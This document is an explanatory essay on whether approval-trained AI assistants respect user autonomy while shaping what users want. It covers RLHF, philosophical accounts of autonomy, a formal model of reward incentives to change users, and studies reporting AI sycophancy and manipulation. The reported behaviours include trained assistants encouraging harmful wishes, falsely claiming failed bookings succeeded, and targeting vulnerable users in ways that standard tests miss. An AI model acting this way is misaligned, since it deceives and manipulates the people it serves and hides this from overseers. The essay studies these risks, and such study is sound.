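# Respecting user autonomy when an AI assistant shapes what its users want

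## The problem: serving preferences that one also changes

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its makers train it partly by collecting signs that people liked its answers and adjusting it to give more answers of that kind. They want it to serve its users' preferences. A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another, whether it shows in a request, a rating or a choice. But preferences also change in response to what people read and hear, and an assistant's users read a lot of its writing. An assistant may therefore serve a want today that its own answers helped produce last month. Preference shaping is any change in what a user wants that the assistant's outputs cause, whether or not anyone intended it. The question is whether an assistant that shapes preferences can still respect its users'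 autonomy.

### How approval trains an assistant

Training begins with a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers first fine-tune this model to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers written by people or other models. Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person shows approval by picking the better one. The developers use a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the preference model (many papers call it a reward model), which gives an answer a numerical score. They adjust it so that, as far as possible, the answers people picked score higher than the ones they passed over. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, and the preference model can provide them because it can also score answers nobody has rated.

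The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training program slightly adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the whole procedure in statistical terms, as using noisy human comparisons to estimate a hidden "utility function", a measure of how desirable each answer is, and then steering the assistant towards answers that rank high on it. Some newer methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, skip the preference model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons. The difference matters little for autonomy, because both approaches train the assistant towards what people approved of.

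Approval signals come from hired raters and from users. Raters compare answers in conversations that are mostly not their own. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two drafts, in a conversation they may have kept going for months. Preference shaping is a more serious problem with users, because earlier answers may have changed the person who is now giving approval.

Developers also train models on more than user approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its Model Spec, and that users like. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the spec sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trains its models on a comparable document, *Claude's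 Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Developers often generate artificial training examples from such documents. Even so, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback plays a central part in training.

The weight given to user approval can greatly affect how an assistant behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and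 too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Rewarding approval unsurprisingly encourages agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned opinions. They preferred the assistants that shared their views and found them more trustworthy and competent.

### Autonomy and deference

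Autonomy means governing oneself by acting on motives that are, in the relevant sense, one's own. The main difficulty is defining that sense, since everyone acts under influences they did not choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the central question is what separates the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of undermining, but they disagree about what exactly goes wrong in them. Their accounts fall into four overlapping families.

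- **Coherence among attitudes.** A person governs herself when the motive she acts on fits the attitude that represents her own point of view, which may be her considered values, her long-term plans or a second-order volition (a desire about which of her desires should move her to act).
- **Responsiveness to reasons.** A person governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does.
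- **Responsiveness to one's own reasoning.** A person governs herself when she can examine a motive in the light of whatever else she believes and wants, and adjust it accordingly, even if many of those beliefs are false.
- **Freedom from outside determination.** A person does not govern herself if events beyond her control fully determine her motives, however sensible those motives are.

The last view, incompatibilism, gives little guidance about assistants. If outside causes fully determine all our motives, then on this view neither someone who talks to an assistant every night nor someone who has never used one governs herself. On the other three views, the two could differ, at least in principle.

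In everyday life, we respect another person's autonomy mostly by deferring to her, which means acting on what she says she wants because she wants it, without first judging whether it is good for her. The last condition reflects a point from Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. On the usual view, we respect someone's will about his own good by doing what he wills because he wills it. Groll argues that one can do this and still be disrespectful. A doctor might follow her patient's wishes because they are his, yet treat them only as the weightiest consideration in her own judgment of what would be best for him. She would then still be the one making the decision. A doctor who defers treats the decision as her patient's to make, rather than making that judgment herself.

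Askell and colleagues want Claude to largely defer to users in small matters. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. They also want Claude to attend to the user's long-term flourishing without paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. These demands rarely conflict when the task is fixing a bug.

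Strictly speaking, an assistant may be unable to respect anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that AI systems are not moral agents and have no duties. Instead, there are norms for how such systems ought to be, and people, above all designers and users, have duties to make the systems meet them. On this view, an assistant respects a user if it behaves as the people responsible for it ought to make it behave. The problem still arises on this reading, which leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the machine.

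### Dana's case

Dana, an invented user, is in an unhappy but not dangerous relationship, and she knows that she tends to explain away what troubles her in it. In January she asks an assistant to point out when she makes excuses for her partner. At first it does. Over the following weeks its answers grow gentler, because its training favoured answers that people rate well, and in conversations like hers those were the comforting ones. Nobody at the company planned this, and none of the answers contains a lie.

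By April, Dana no longer wants to be challenged and asks only for reassurance. She rates the assistant higher than she did in January, and when a friend asks about the change, she thinks it over and says she is glad of it. Suppose also that she would still want to be challenged if the assistant had kept challenging her. Either request could be the wiser one, since she may have been too hard on herself in January.

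People do bring such matters to assistants. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found users asking "does he love me" and "did I handle it correctly" and accepting the verdicts they got. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those that could distort their judgment.

Dana's case is a variant of one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In the original, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but then she wants fast food and tells it to disregard that instruction. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it does this better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly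 satisfied with a way of eating that might have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority. Dana's case adds a complication, because the standard by which she rates the assistant's answers has moved towards what it was already giving her.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of the following claims is plausible taken alone.

1. To respect a user's autonomy is to act on preferences that are the user's own.
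2. The assistant's outputs shape those preferences.
3. Preferences shaped by the party that gains approval from them are not the user's own.

Together, these claims imply that the assistant cannot respect Dana's autonomy. Its answers helped to produce her April preference for reassurance (claim 2). The assistant gains approval from that preference, so the preference is not her own (claim 3), and acting on it does not respect her autonomy (claim 1). Dana gave her January instruction before the assistant had any influence on her, but she has since withdrawn it. Holding a person to the preferences she had at one time, so that her later changes of mind count for nothing, is lock-in, which would be a strange way to respect her self-government. The argument applies only where the assistant influences what the user wants, so it does not cover a request to convert miles into kilometres. Anyone who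 thinks the assistant can respect autonomy where it has such influence has to reject or weaken at least one of the claims.

Claim 2 is the hardest to deny, because denying it means assuming that people's preferences are already formed and that an assistant merely finds out what they are. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers decades of work in psychology and economics against that view. People judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the two figures contain the same information. After choosing between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Their answers also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If that is right, an assistant slightly shapes Dana's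 preferences just by asking what kind of support she would like.

Most of this evidence concerns people and their surroundings in general. It makes it very likely that assistants shape preferences, but it is little help in estimating how much. For many users, the effect may be slight compared with that of friends, family and work. But Dana is, by stipulation, a user for whom it is not slight, and one such user is enough to raise the problem.

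Developers could try to make claim 2 false by tying the assistant to whatever the user wanted at the outset. I doubt that anyone could defend this as neutral, because an assistant that is still challenging Dana in April is influencing her too, back toward what she wanted in January. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that help them grow. In its experiments, stronger anchoring to past preferences consistently made the population as a whole worse off.

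Claim 1 looks easier to revise. Under one revision, respecting a person means respecting her right to decide, whatever the origin of her decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who claims authority over a part of her life denies that anyone else may control it unless she authorises them, and she need not first show where her wants came from. Dana is an adult who asks for reassurance, so the assistant respects her by giving it. Adults treat one another like this most of the time. The problem is that an assistant could then respect its users perfectly while producing in them, one after another, the wants that are easiest to satisfy.

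Another revision is to respect people's capacity for self-government rather than their particular preferences. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish "thin" respect, which means not preventing people from living autonomously, from a "thicker" kind, which means supporting them in becoming autonomous. Before giving Dana the comfort she wants now, an assistant with the thicker aim might remind her what she asked for in January and help her become better able to think the relationship through. But then someone other than Dana, in practice a company, has to judge what supports her capacities, and that judgment can easily become paternalistic.

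Claim 3 is too strong as it stands. Teachers shape their pupils' tastes and enjoy being liked for it. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking may earn the patient's lasting gratitude, and nobody thinks the wish to stay off cigarettes is therefore the doctor's. On a strict coherence account, Dana's April preference is hers if it fits the attitudes that make up her point of view, however she came by it. She also seems to meet Askell and colleagues' standard for acceptable reliance on Claude, which is that the person "would endorse" it "on reflection".

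But someone who rejects claim 3 entirely has no basis for objecting to a hypnotist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives this as a standard criticism of accounts that consider only a person's present attitudes: someone who interferes with her higher-order desires can leave her approving of exactly what he planted, and most of us would hesitate to call her autonomous. Anyone who rejects claim 3 therefore needs another way to distinguish influences that leave a person's preferences her own from those that don't. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises the same question when it asks whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage "legitimate preference alteration", and what, if anything, would count as legitimate.

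The mention of approval in claim 3 suggests one possible complaint. A critic may object to the reason the assistant's answers grew gentler, even if she accepts that Dana changed and that the assistant contributed. Gentle answers had scored well in training, and they would have scored well whatever was going on in Dana's relationship. A good teacher's influence is different to the extent that he would stop encouraging a pupil to study chemistry if it made the pupil miserable. If this is the real complaint, an assistant whose influence did follow Dana's reasons could change her preferences and still leave them hers. It is much less clear how anyone would check whether an assistant's influence meets that condition. The obvious way is to ask Dana, who says she is glad, but her gladness resulted from the same three months of answers.

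## Why training on approval can reward changing the user

Carroll and colleagues used a formal model to show how training can favour a change like Dana's without anyone intending it. An assistant's reward depends partly on the user's standards, so if its answers can change those standards, it may earn the most reward by changing them.

### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns the step a numerical reward. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout. That suits chess, where checkmate is worth as much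 on move 60 as on move 20, but it works less well for a person's ratings, because what the person approves of can change along the way.

Carroll and colleagues instead propose the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a five-part model in which the reward function can change along with the person.

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as everything said so far in a conversation.
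- A is the set of actions, such as the answers an assistant could give next.
- Θ is the set of evaluative states the person could be in. A single evaluative state, θ, covers everything that affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each combination of world and person at the next step, given how both are now and what the system does.
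- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, as a person in evaluative state θ would judge it.

The transition rule allows preference shaping because the user's next preferences, θₜ₊₁, can depend on the assistant's action, aₜ. The model doesn't specify which θ to use when scoring a given step. Dana would score the same gentle answer differently in January and April, and her preferences from either month could also be used to score the answers she received in the other. Anyone who wants a single total to maximise has to choose which preferences to use. A developer who treats all ratings as coming from one fixed reward function has also made this choice, probably without noticing.

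Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influenced someone by comparing it with a policy of doing nothing, written here as π₀. A policy π influences the person if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) differs from P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀), that is, if it changes the probability of any sequence of evaluative states she might go through. A change that happens while she is using the system is therefore not necessarily influence, since Dana, for example, might have tired of criticism by April anyway.

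An objective is the total reward that training is meant to maximise. It creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition does not depend on intention. For example, if developers rewarded a system only for behaving at random, and random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would count as creating an incentive for influence even though the changes added nothing to the reward.

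### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the simplest example, Bob has two states, natural and influenced, and he rates the same actions differently in each. He dislikes conspiracy theories in his natural state and is a conspiracy theorist in his influenced state. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the content −100 and being left alone +10, but once influenced he rates them +100 and −100.

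Suppose Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and define it as the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob is still his natural self, and each later one scores 100. Over n steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100(n − 1), while leaving Bob alone scores 10n. Exposure scores lower over one or two steps, but over three it scores 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. If the horizon (the number of steps counted in the total) is three or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him one. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

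Now suppose that Bob judges the whole history from θₙ, his state after the last step. This is final reward, the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ) over all steps. Influenced Bob gives +100 even to the first exposure, which he hated at the time. His original objection doesn't affect the total, because he scores every step from his final state.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone (either objective) | Always expose, real-time reward | Always expose, final reward |
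|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Real-time reward scores each action by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The system therefore loses reward when it overrides the preferences he had before it influenced him, and influencing him is worthwhile only if later rewards make up for that loss. Final reward scores every action by the preferences Bob ends up with, so the system loses nothing by influencing him and gains reward from the first step.

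### Which objective approval training resembles

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of chat assistants to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them. If each token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at one time, counts as a step, an answer can influence the rater over several hundred steps before he chooses. It may flatter him, sound more authoritative than it should, or leave out whatever would have made him doubt it. He then scores the whole answer, including its opening lines, by the views he holds after that influence.

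The comparison is loose, and Carroll and colleagues say it somewhat stretches the idea of preference change. It also requires every rater to return to the same starting state before reading the next answer. In a few minutes, a rater mostly changes his opinion of one answer, which is very different from what happens to Dana between January and April.

Dividing the process into steps differently changes the result. If a whole answer is one step, the same training resembles what Carroll and colleagues call a "myopic" objective, one that counts only the next answer's score. If users rate every answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down and developers maximise the total over a conversation, the result is close to real-time reward. The thumbs ratings that OpenAI used in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o would fit that description only if training added them up over many turns instead of rewarding each answer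 separately.

Training on users' own ratings gives an assistant a direct incentive to influence those users. When the ratings come from hired raters, the direct incentive is to influence the raters instead, and the assistant may or may not carry the same habits over to users.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, including ones that privilege a person's earlier, idealised or unanimous preferences, and find faults in each.

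### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case suggests that influencing a user increases a system's reward if the system has enough time to benefit. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. There, a person starts in one evaluative state, and only one particular action can move her to another. The change is permanent, and nothing is random. If the system can get a higher long-run average score per step from the altered person than it ever could from the original person, real-time reward creates an incentive to alter her, provided the horizon is long enough.

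The proof works because changing the user brings a fixed loss, while the gain recurs at every later step, so enough steps will always make up the loss. Bob does not meet the exact conditions, since he reverts when left alone, but the arithmetic is the same. The first exposure earns 110 less than leaving him alone would, and each later one earns 90 more, so two later exposures are enough to make up the loss.

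The theorem doesn't show how long is long enough for a real person, and it doesn't imply that the changed person is worse off. If a therapy chatbot helps someone out of a depression, she may well give higher scores afterwards, and the theorem would apply to her too.

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence the user, but it also leaves the later damage from influence out of the objective. With a short horizon, a system cannot carry out a plan in training that takes more steps than an episode contains, and it has less time to make up any reward it gives up to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the later damage with clickbait. A misleading headline earns more immediate reward than ordinary news, but it disillusions the user, who then gives lower rewards from that point on. In their example, a system with a one-step objective serves clickbait to any user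 who still trusts it, while a system with a longer horizon serves news until the last step, when there are no later losses to count. YouTube became interested in longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may reward a slower kind of influence, such as encouraging compulsive use. Influence can even be rewarded only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 at every step, while influencing the person earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find nothing wrong.

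A one-step objective would not help Dana much. It would not reward the assistant for what she will want in April. But if people in her position already rate gentle answers more highly in January, it would reward gentle answers then, and what she wants would change as a side effect.

A one-step system may also turn into a long-horizon one when its developers keep retraining it. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the viewing session would last if the user saw that video next. The length of a session also depends on what the system recommends afterwards. Each time the company retrains the predictor on new sessions, its predictions reflect the latest recommendation policy, and the next policy improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle ends in the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would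 have found. Prediction errors and changing audiences may well prevent that in practice. Still, the same process could occur if developers chose an assistant's answers by predicting how they would affect whether users return next month.

### Drift without any planning

In more recent formal work, users' preferences shift even though nothing in the system plans ahead. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a text or image generator that developers repeatedly retrain on the outputs users pick. In each round, the generator produces several candidates, and users are more likely to pick those that match their current preferences. After each retraining, users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the new generator's average output.

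If developers train only on users' picks, an output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one the generator produces, and by then users' preferences have moved to match it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", which differs from lock-in in the earlier sense because these users' preferences do move. Many outputs could win, depending on which had the early advantage, so a small accident at the start may decide what everyone ends up wanting.

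Wei and colleagues find that developers can prevent this by mixing a large enough share of fixed reference data into every round of training. The process then settles on a single outcome, whatever the starting point. This protects variety, but it is an odd way to protect autonomy, because the single outcome includes the users' preferences as well as the generator's outputs. Users end up wanting the same things wherever they began, and what they want depends partly on the data the developers chose. Wei and colleagues also propose an efficient way to choose reference data to steer the outcome.

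They tested their results on small image and text generators. They assumed in their model that users drift steadily towards what they see, so the results cannot show how fast real users drift, or whether they keep drifting for long. The results do make it less reassuring that today's assistants do not plan years ahead.

### Can an assistant do nothing?

The definition of influence requires a do-nothing policy, but it is unclear what that would be for an assistant. If Dana describes a quarrel and gets no reply, she may well read something into the silence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call their own do-nothing option in the clickbait example, ordinary news, somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have the same problem, and have compared those algorithms with a newest-first feed, random recommendations and no platform at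 all.

The choice of baseline can change whether the assistant counts as having influenced Dana. The gentle assistant did influence her compared with one that kept challenging her, since we are supposing that she would then still have wanted to be challenged. Nobody knows whether it influenced her compared with having no assistant. Kanwal and Tran, who extend the DR-MDP, separate the system's actions from its "interaction structure", which is how a product presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers control this structure, but a baseline that left it in place would count its effects as part of the user's natural development, even if a badly placed feedback button changed her more than any single answer did.

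This objection is weaker than it first seems, because the baseline determines what counts as influence, not which policy gets the most total approval. If gentle answers would get more approval from Dana over the spring than challenging ones, training on total approval favours gentle answers, whether or not their effect on her is called influence.

### From an incentive to a trained assistant

The incentive to influence users applies to optimal policies, and no company trains an assistant to the optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical account of why this kind of training increases flattery, has the same limitation, because it assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, and real training has neither. It still supports part of the case by tracing the flattery to the preferences people express when they compare answers. If that account is right, a preference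 model that learned those preferences perfectly would still reward flattery.

Training must also contain the influence it is supposed to reward. If training conversations last a few turns and raters judge strangers' conversations, nothing in the data connects a gentle answer in January with a high rating in April. The match between real training methods and the objectives in the model depends on three further assumptions:

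- what the system observes is enough to tell it what evaluative state the person is in;
- different people change in the same ways;
- training covers the full range of situations and people.

When these fail, the preference model learns a mixture of judgments from different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues expect that optimising this mixture would still create bad incentives, but that they would be much harder to identify.

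Users may also resist, unlike Bob, who changes whenever the system acts on him and never protects himself. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) analyses people who respond to a recommender by changing how often they click. A passive user who always clicks drifts significantly from her initial opinion, while a user who adapts her clicking can keep the drift below a limit and still get some value from the platform. This limits the problem only for people who mind drifting. Dana is glad of her change, so she has no reason to resist it. In the same analysis, users who care much more about the content than about the drift do no better by adapting than by always clicking.

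For these reasons, the incentive is poor evidence that trained assistants behave this way. Only experiments can settle whether they do, and the incentive is a good reason to run them.

### One number for a person's values

The model represents everything Bob cares about at a given moment by a single number for each step. Carroll and colleagues define these numbers as whatever the best available technique would learn from the person in her current state. Such techniques pick up mistakes and passing moods along with values. For example, a technique might infer from a beginner's chess moves that he is trying to lose. θ may therefore change even when the person's values don't. If Dana had stopped wanting criticism because she learned something reassuring about her partner, the model would record a new evaluative state, although only a belief had changed.

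Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs with a separate variable and divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. They also propose limiting how much conflict between the layers a system may cause over time. This is closer to how people are, but the system they sketch still pursues a single quantity, the person's true well-being over the whole history, which it can only estimate.

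Adding up scores from different evaluative states is even more doubtful. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her ordinary state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her altered state, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by the same margin in both states. Yet the best policy under real-time reward influences her at every step but the last, because she gives everything higher scores in the altered state. Similarly, if Dana rates her assistant higher in April than in January, she may be getting better help or she may have become easier to please, and the ratings would look the same in either case.

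A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers in Bob's case are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Three steps of exposure total 100, even counting his initial distress, while three steps of peace total 30. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 from natural Bob, and that a life is as good as the sum of its moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting natural Bob raise his objection from −100 to −10,000 wouldn't help, because influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could go on indefinitely.

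Even if everyone agreed on the payoffs, they would not be enough to tell whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs for Diana as for Bob. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once she has energy. Most people will think better of the trainer than of the system that converts Bob. One difference might be that Diana, even on the couch, would like to be someone who exercises, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. The DR-MDP has no direct way to express a preference about which preferences to have, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such preferences might capture more clearly what makes influence legitimate.

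## What studies of assistants show about approval and self-direction

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether an incentive to influence users has any effect in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users.

### Training a model on simulated approval

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They used other language models to simulate users and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the assistant, then trained it towards the answers that users had liked and away from those they had disliked. They used about 128,000 opening situations, divided among four kinds of conversation.

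| Conversation | What pleased the simulated users | What the assistant did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about a problem such as drug use | Support for a harmful wish they had expressed | Encouraged the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claimed success, or discouraged the purchase |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | Led many more users to try it |
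| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the original model hardly ever gave such answers, and the training method can only reinforce what the model writes. They got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

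In the therapy conversations, the user arrives with a harmful wish and the assistant learns to go along with it, which someone with a very simple view of deference might defend. In the advice conversations, the user arrives undecided, and the assistant's answers affect what he goes on to do. This is closer to preference shaping, but less realistic. The simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

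In another version of the therapy conversations, only some users rewarded harmful answers. Their background descriptions suggested that they were easily persuaded or too dependent on the assistant, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when the first group was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and to answer everyone else appropriately. This behavior gets the most approval from a mixed population. It is also hard to detect from averages. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the assistant trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as it had before training.

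The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking conversations the assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings and discouraged users from booking instead. When the researchers let one of the trained assistants write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user. Although such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, it is a reason not to accept an assistant's stated concern for a user's well-being as evidence that it is respecting that user.

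The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment did not test a slow change like Dana's. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment also had no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that, given the 2% result, it is enough if a small minority of real people reward harmful answers. That is a fair point, but they chose the minority in advance and made its members identifiable from the conversations, so the experiment does not show whether real users' ratings follow such a pattern.

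### Where flattery enters training

Recent work suggests that much of an assistant's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is present before the training on preferences that researchers often blame for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. It measured how often each version gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. Models that had only learned to imitate demonstrations already scored at least 92% as high on flattery as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

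The advice measure is the most relevant to someone like Dana. The models scored 41% to 53% on it before any fine-tuning, 75% to 84% after imitating demonstrations, and 74% to 88% after preference training, so by far the largest rise came from the demonstrations.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five lineages and found two separate behaviours. The first was shifting towards someone's claim about the answer when the prompt contained one. Every model did this, even before fine-tuning, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. The second was dropping an earlier answer when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Models largely kept their answers before fine-tuning, but every later version dropped them more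 often, including versions trained only on demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models before fine-tuning gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. The difference may come from the tests. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that went from simple disagreement to citing sources, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Yielding to a cited source is rather different from yielding to "I don't think that's right".

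These results make it hard to treat approval training as the only source of flattery, or perhaps even the main one. They don't rule out approval as a cause, because demonstrations are answers that somebody considered good, and existing models write some of them. People's taste for agreement may therefore enter training a stage earlier than researchers had assumed. The results also don't show what happens when a developer adds ratings from users in the middle of their own conversations, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

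### A release that users liked

Users' approval misled OpenAI both in training the flattering GPT-4o update and in deciding to release it, according to the company's account. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The company's own tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

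Users' feedback also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored it along with other signals after the release and could tell within two days that something was wrong. Feedback can therefore still be useful, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The episode is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it offers only an early assessment of how the changes combined. Its account also covers the model's behavior and doesn't establish whether what anyone wanted changed during those few days.

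In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later tire of. It would not help Dana, whose satisfaction has only grown, and it may even reward the assistant for causing changes like hers.

### What Claude's users approved of

The largest set of evidence about real users comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

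- **Distortion of beliefs.** The assistant might leave the user with a false picture of reality. A severe case would be one in which it confirms a delusion.
- **Distortion of value judgments.** The user hands moral judgments over to the assistant. In a severe case she does this systematically, telling it for example that she trusts only its ethical guidance.
- **Distortion of actions.** The user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, and in a severe case she does so in many parts of her life.

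To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify the conversations. Over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one step of human judges' ratings on a four-step scale from none to severe. That is good enough for identifying broad patterns, though one step can separate a moderate case from a severe one.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.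 An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask about their private lives.

In the worst cases, the assistant mostly validated what users already believed and only rarely invented falsehoods. Users sought this validation, built on it and returned for more. Nearly all the users who got value judgments from it had asked for them, and few pushed back. Sharma and colleagues therefore allow that their findings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Because people reasonably defer to doctors, for example, they count deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that are not true to the person's values. A user who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may be giving up her judgment or using the answer to form one, and counting such questions doesn't show which.

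The researchers looked for signs within the same conversation that distortion had actually happened. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people came to believe in conspiracies and ended relationships because of them. Others sent messages that the assistant had drafted, then told it that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the assistant.

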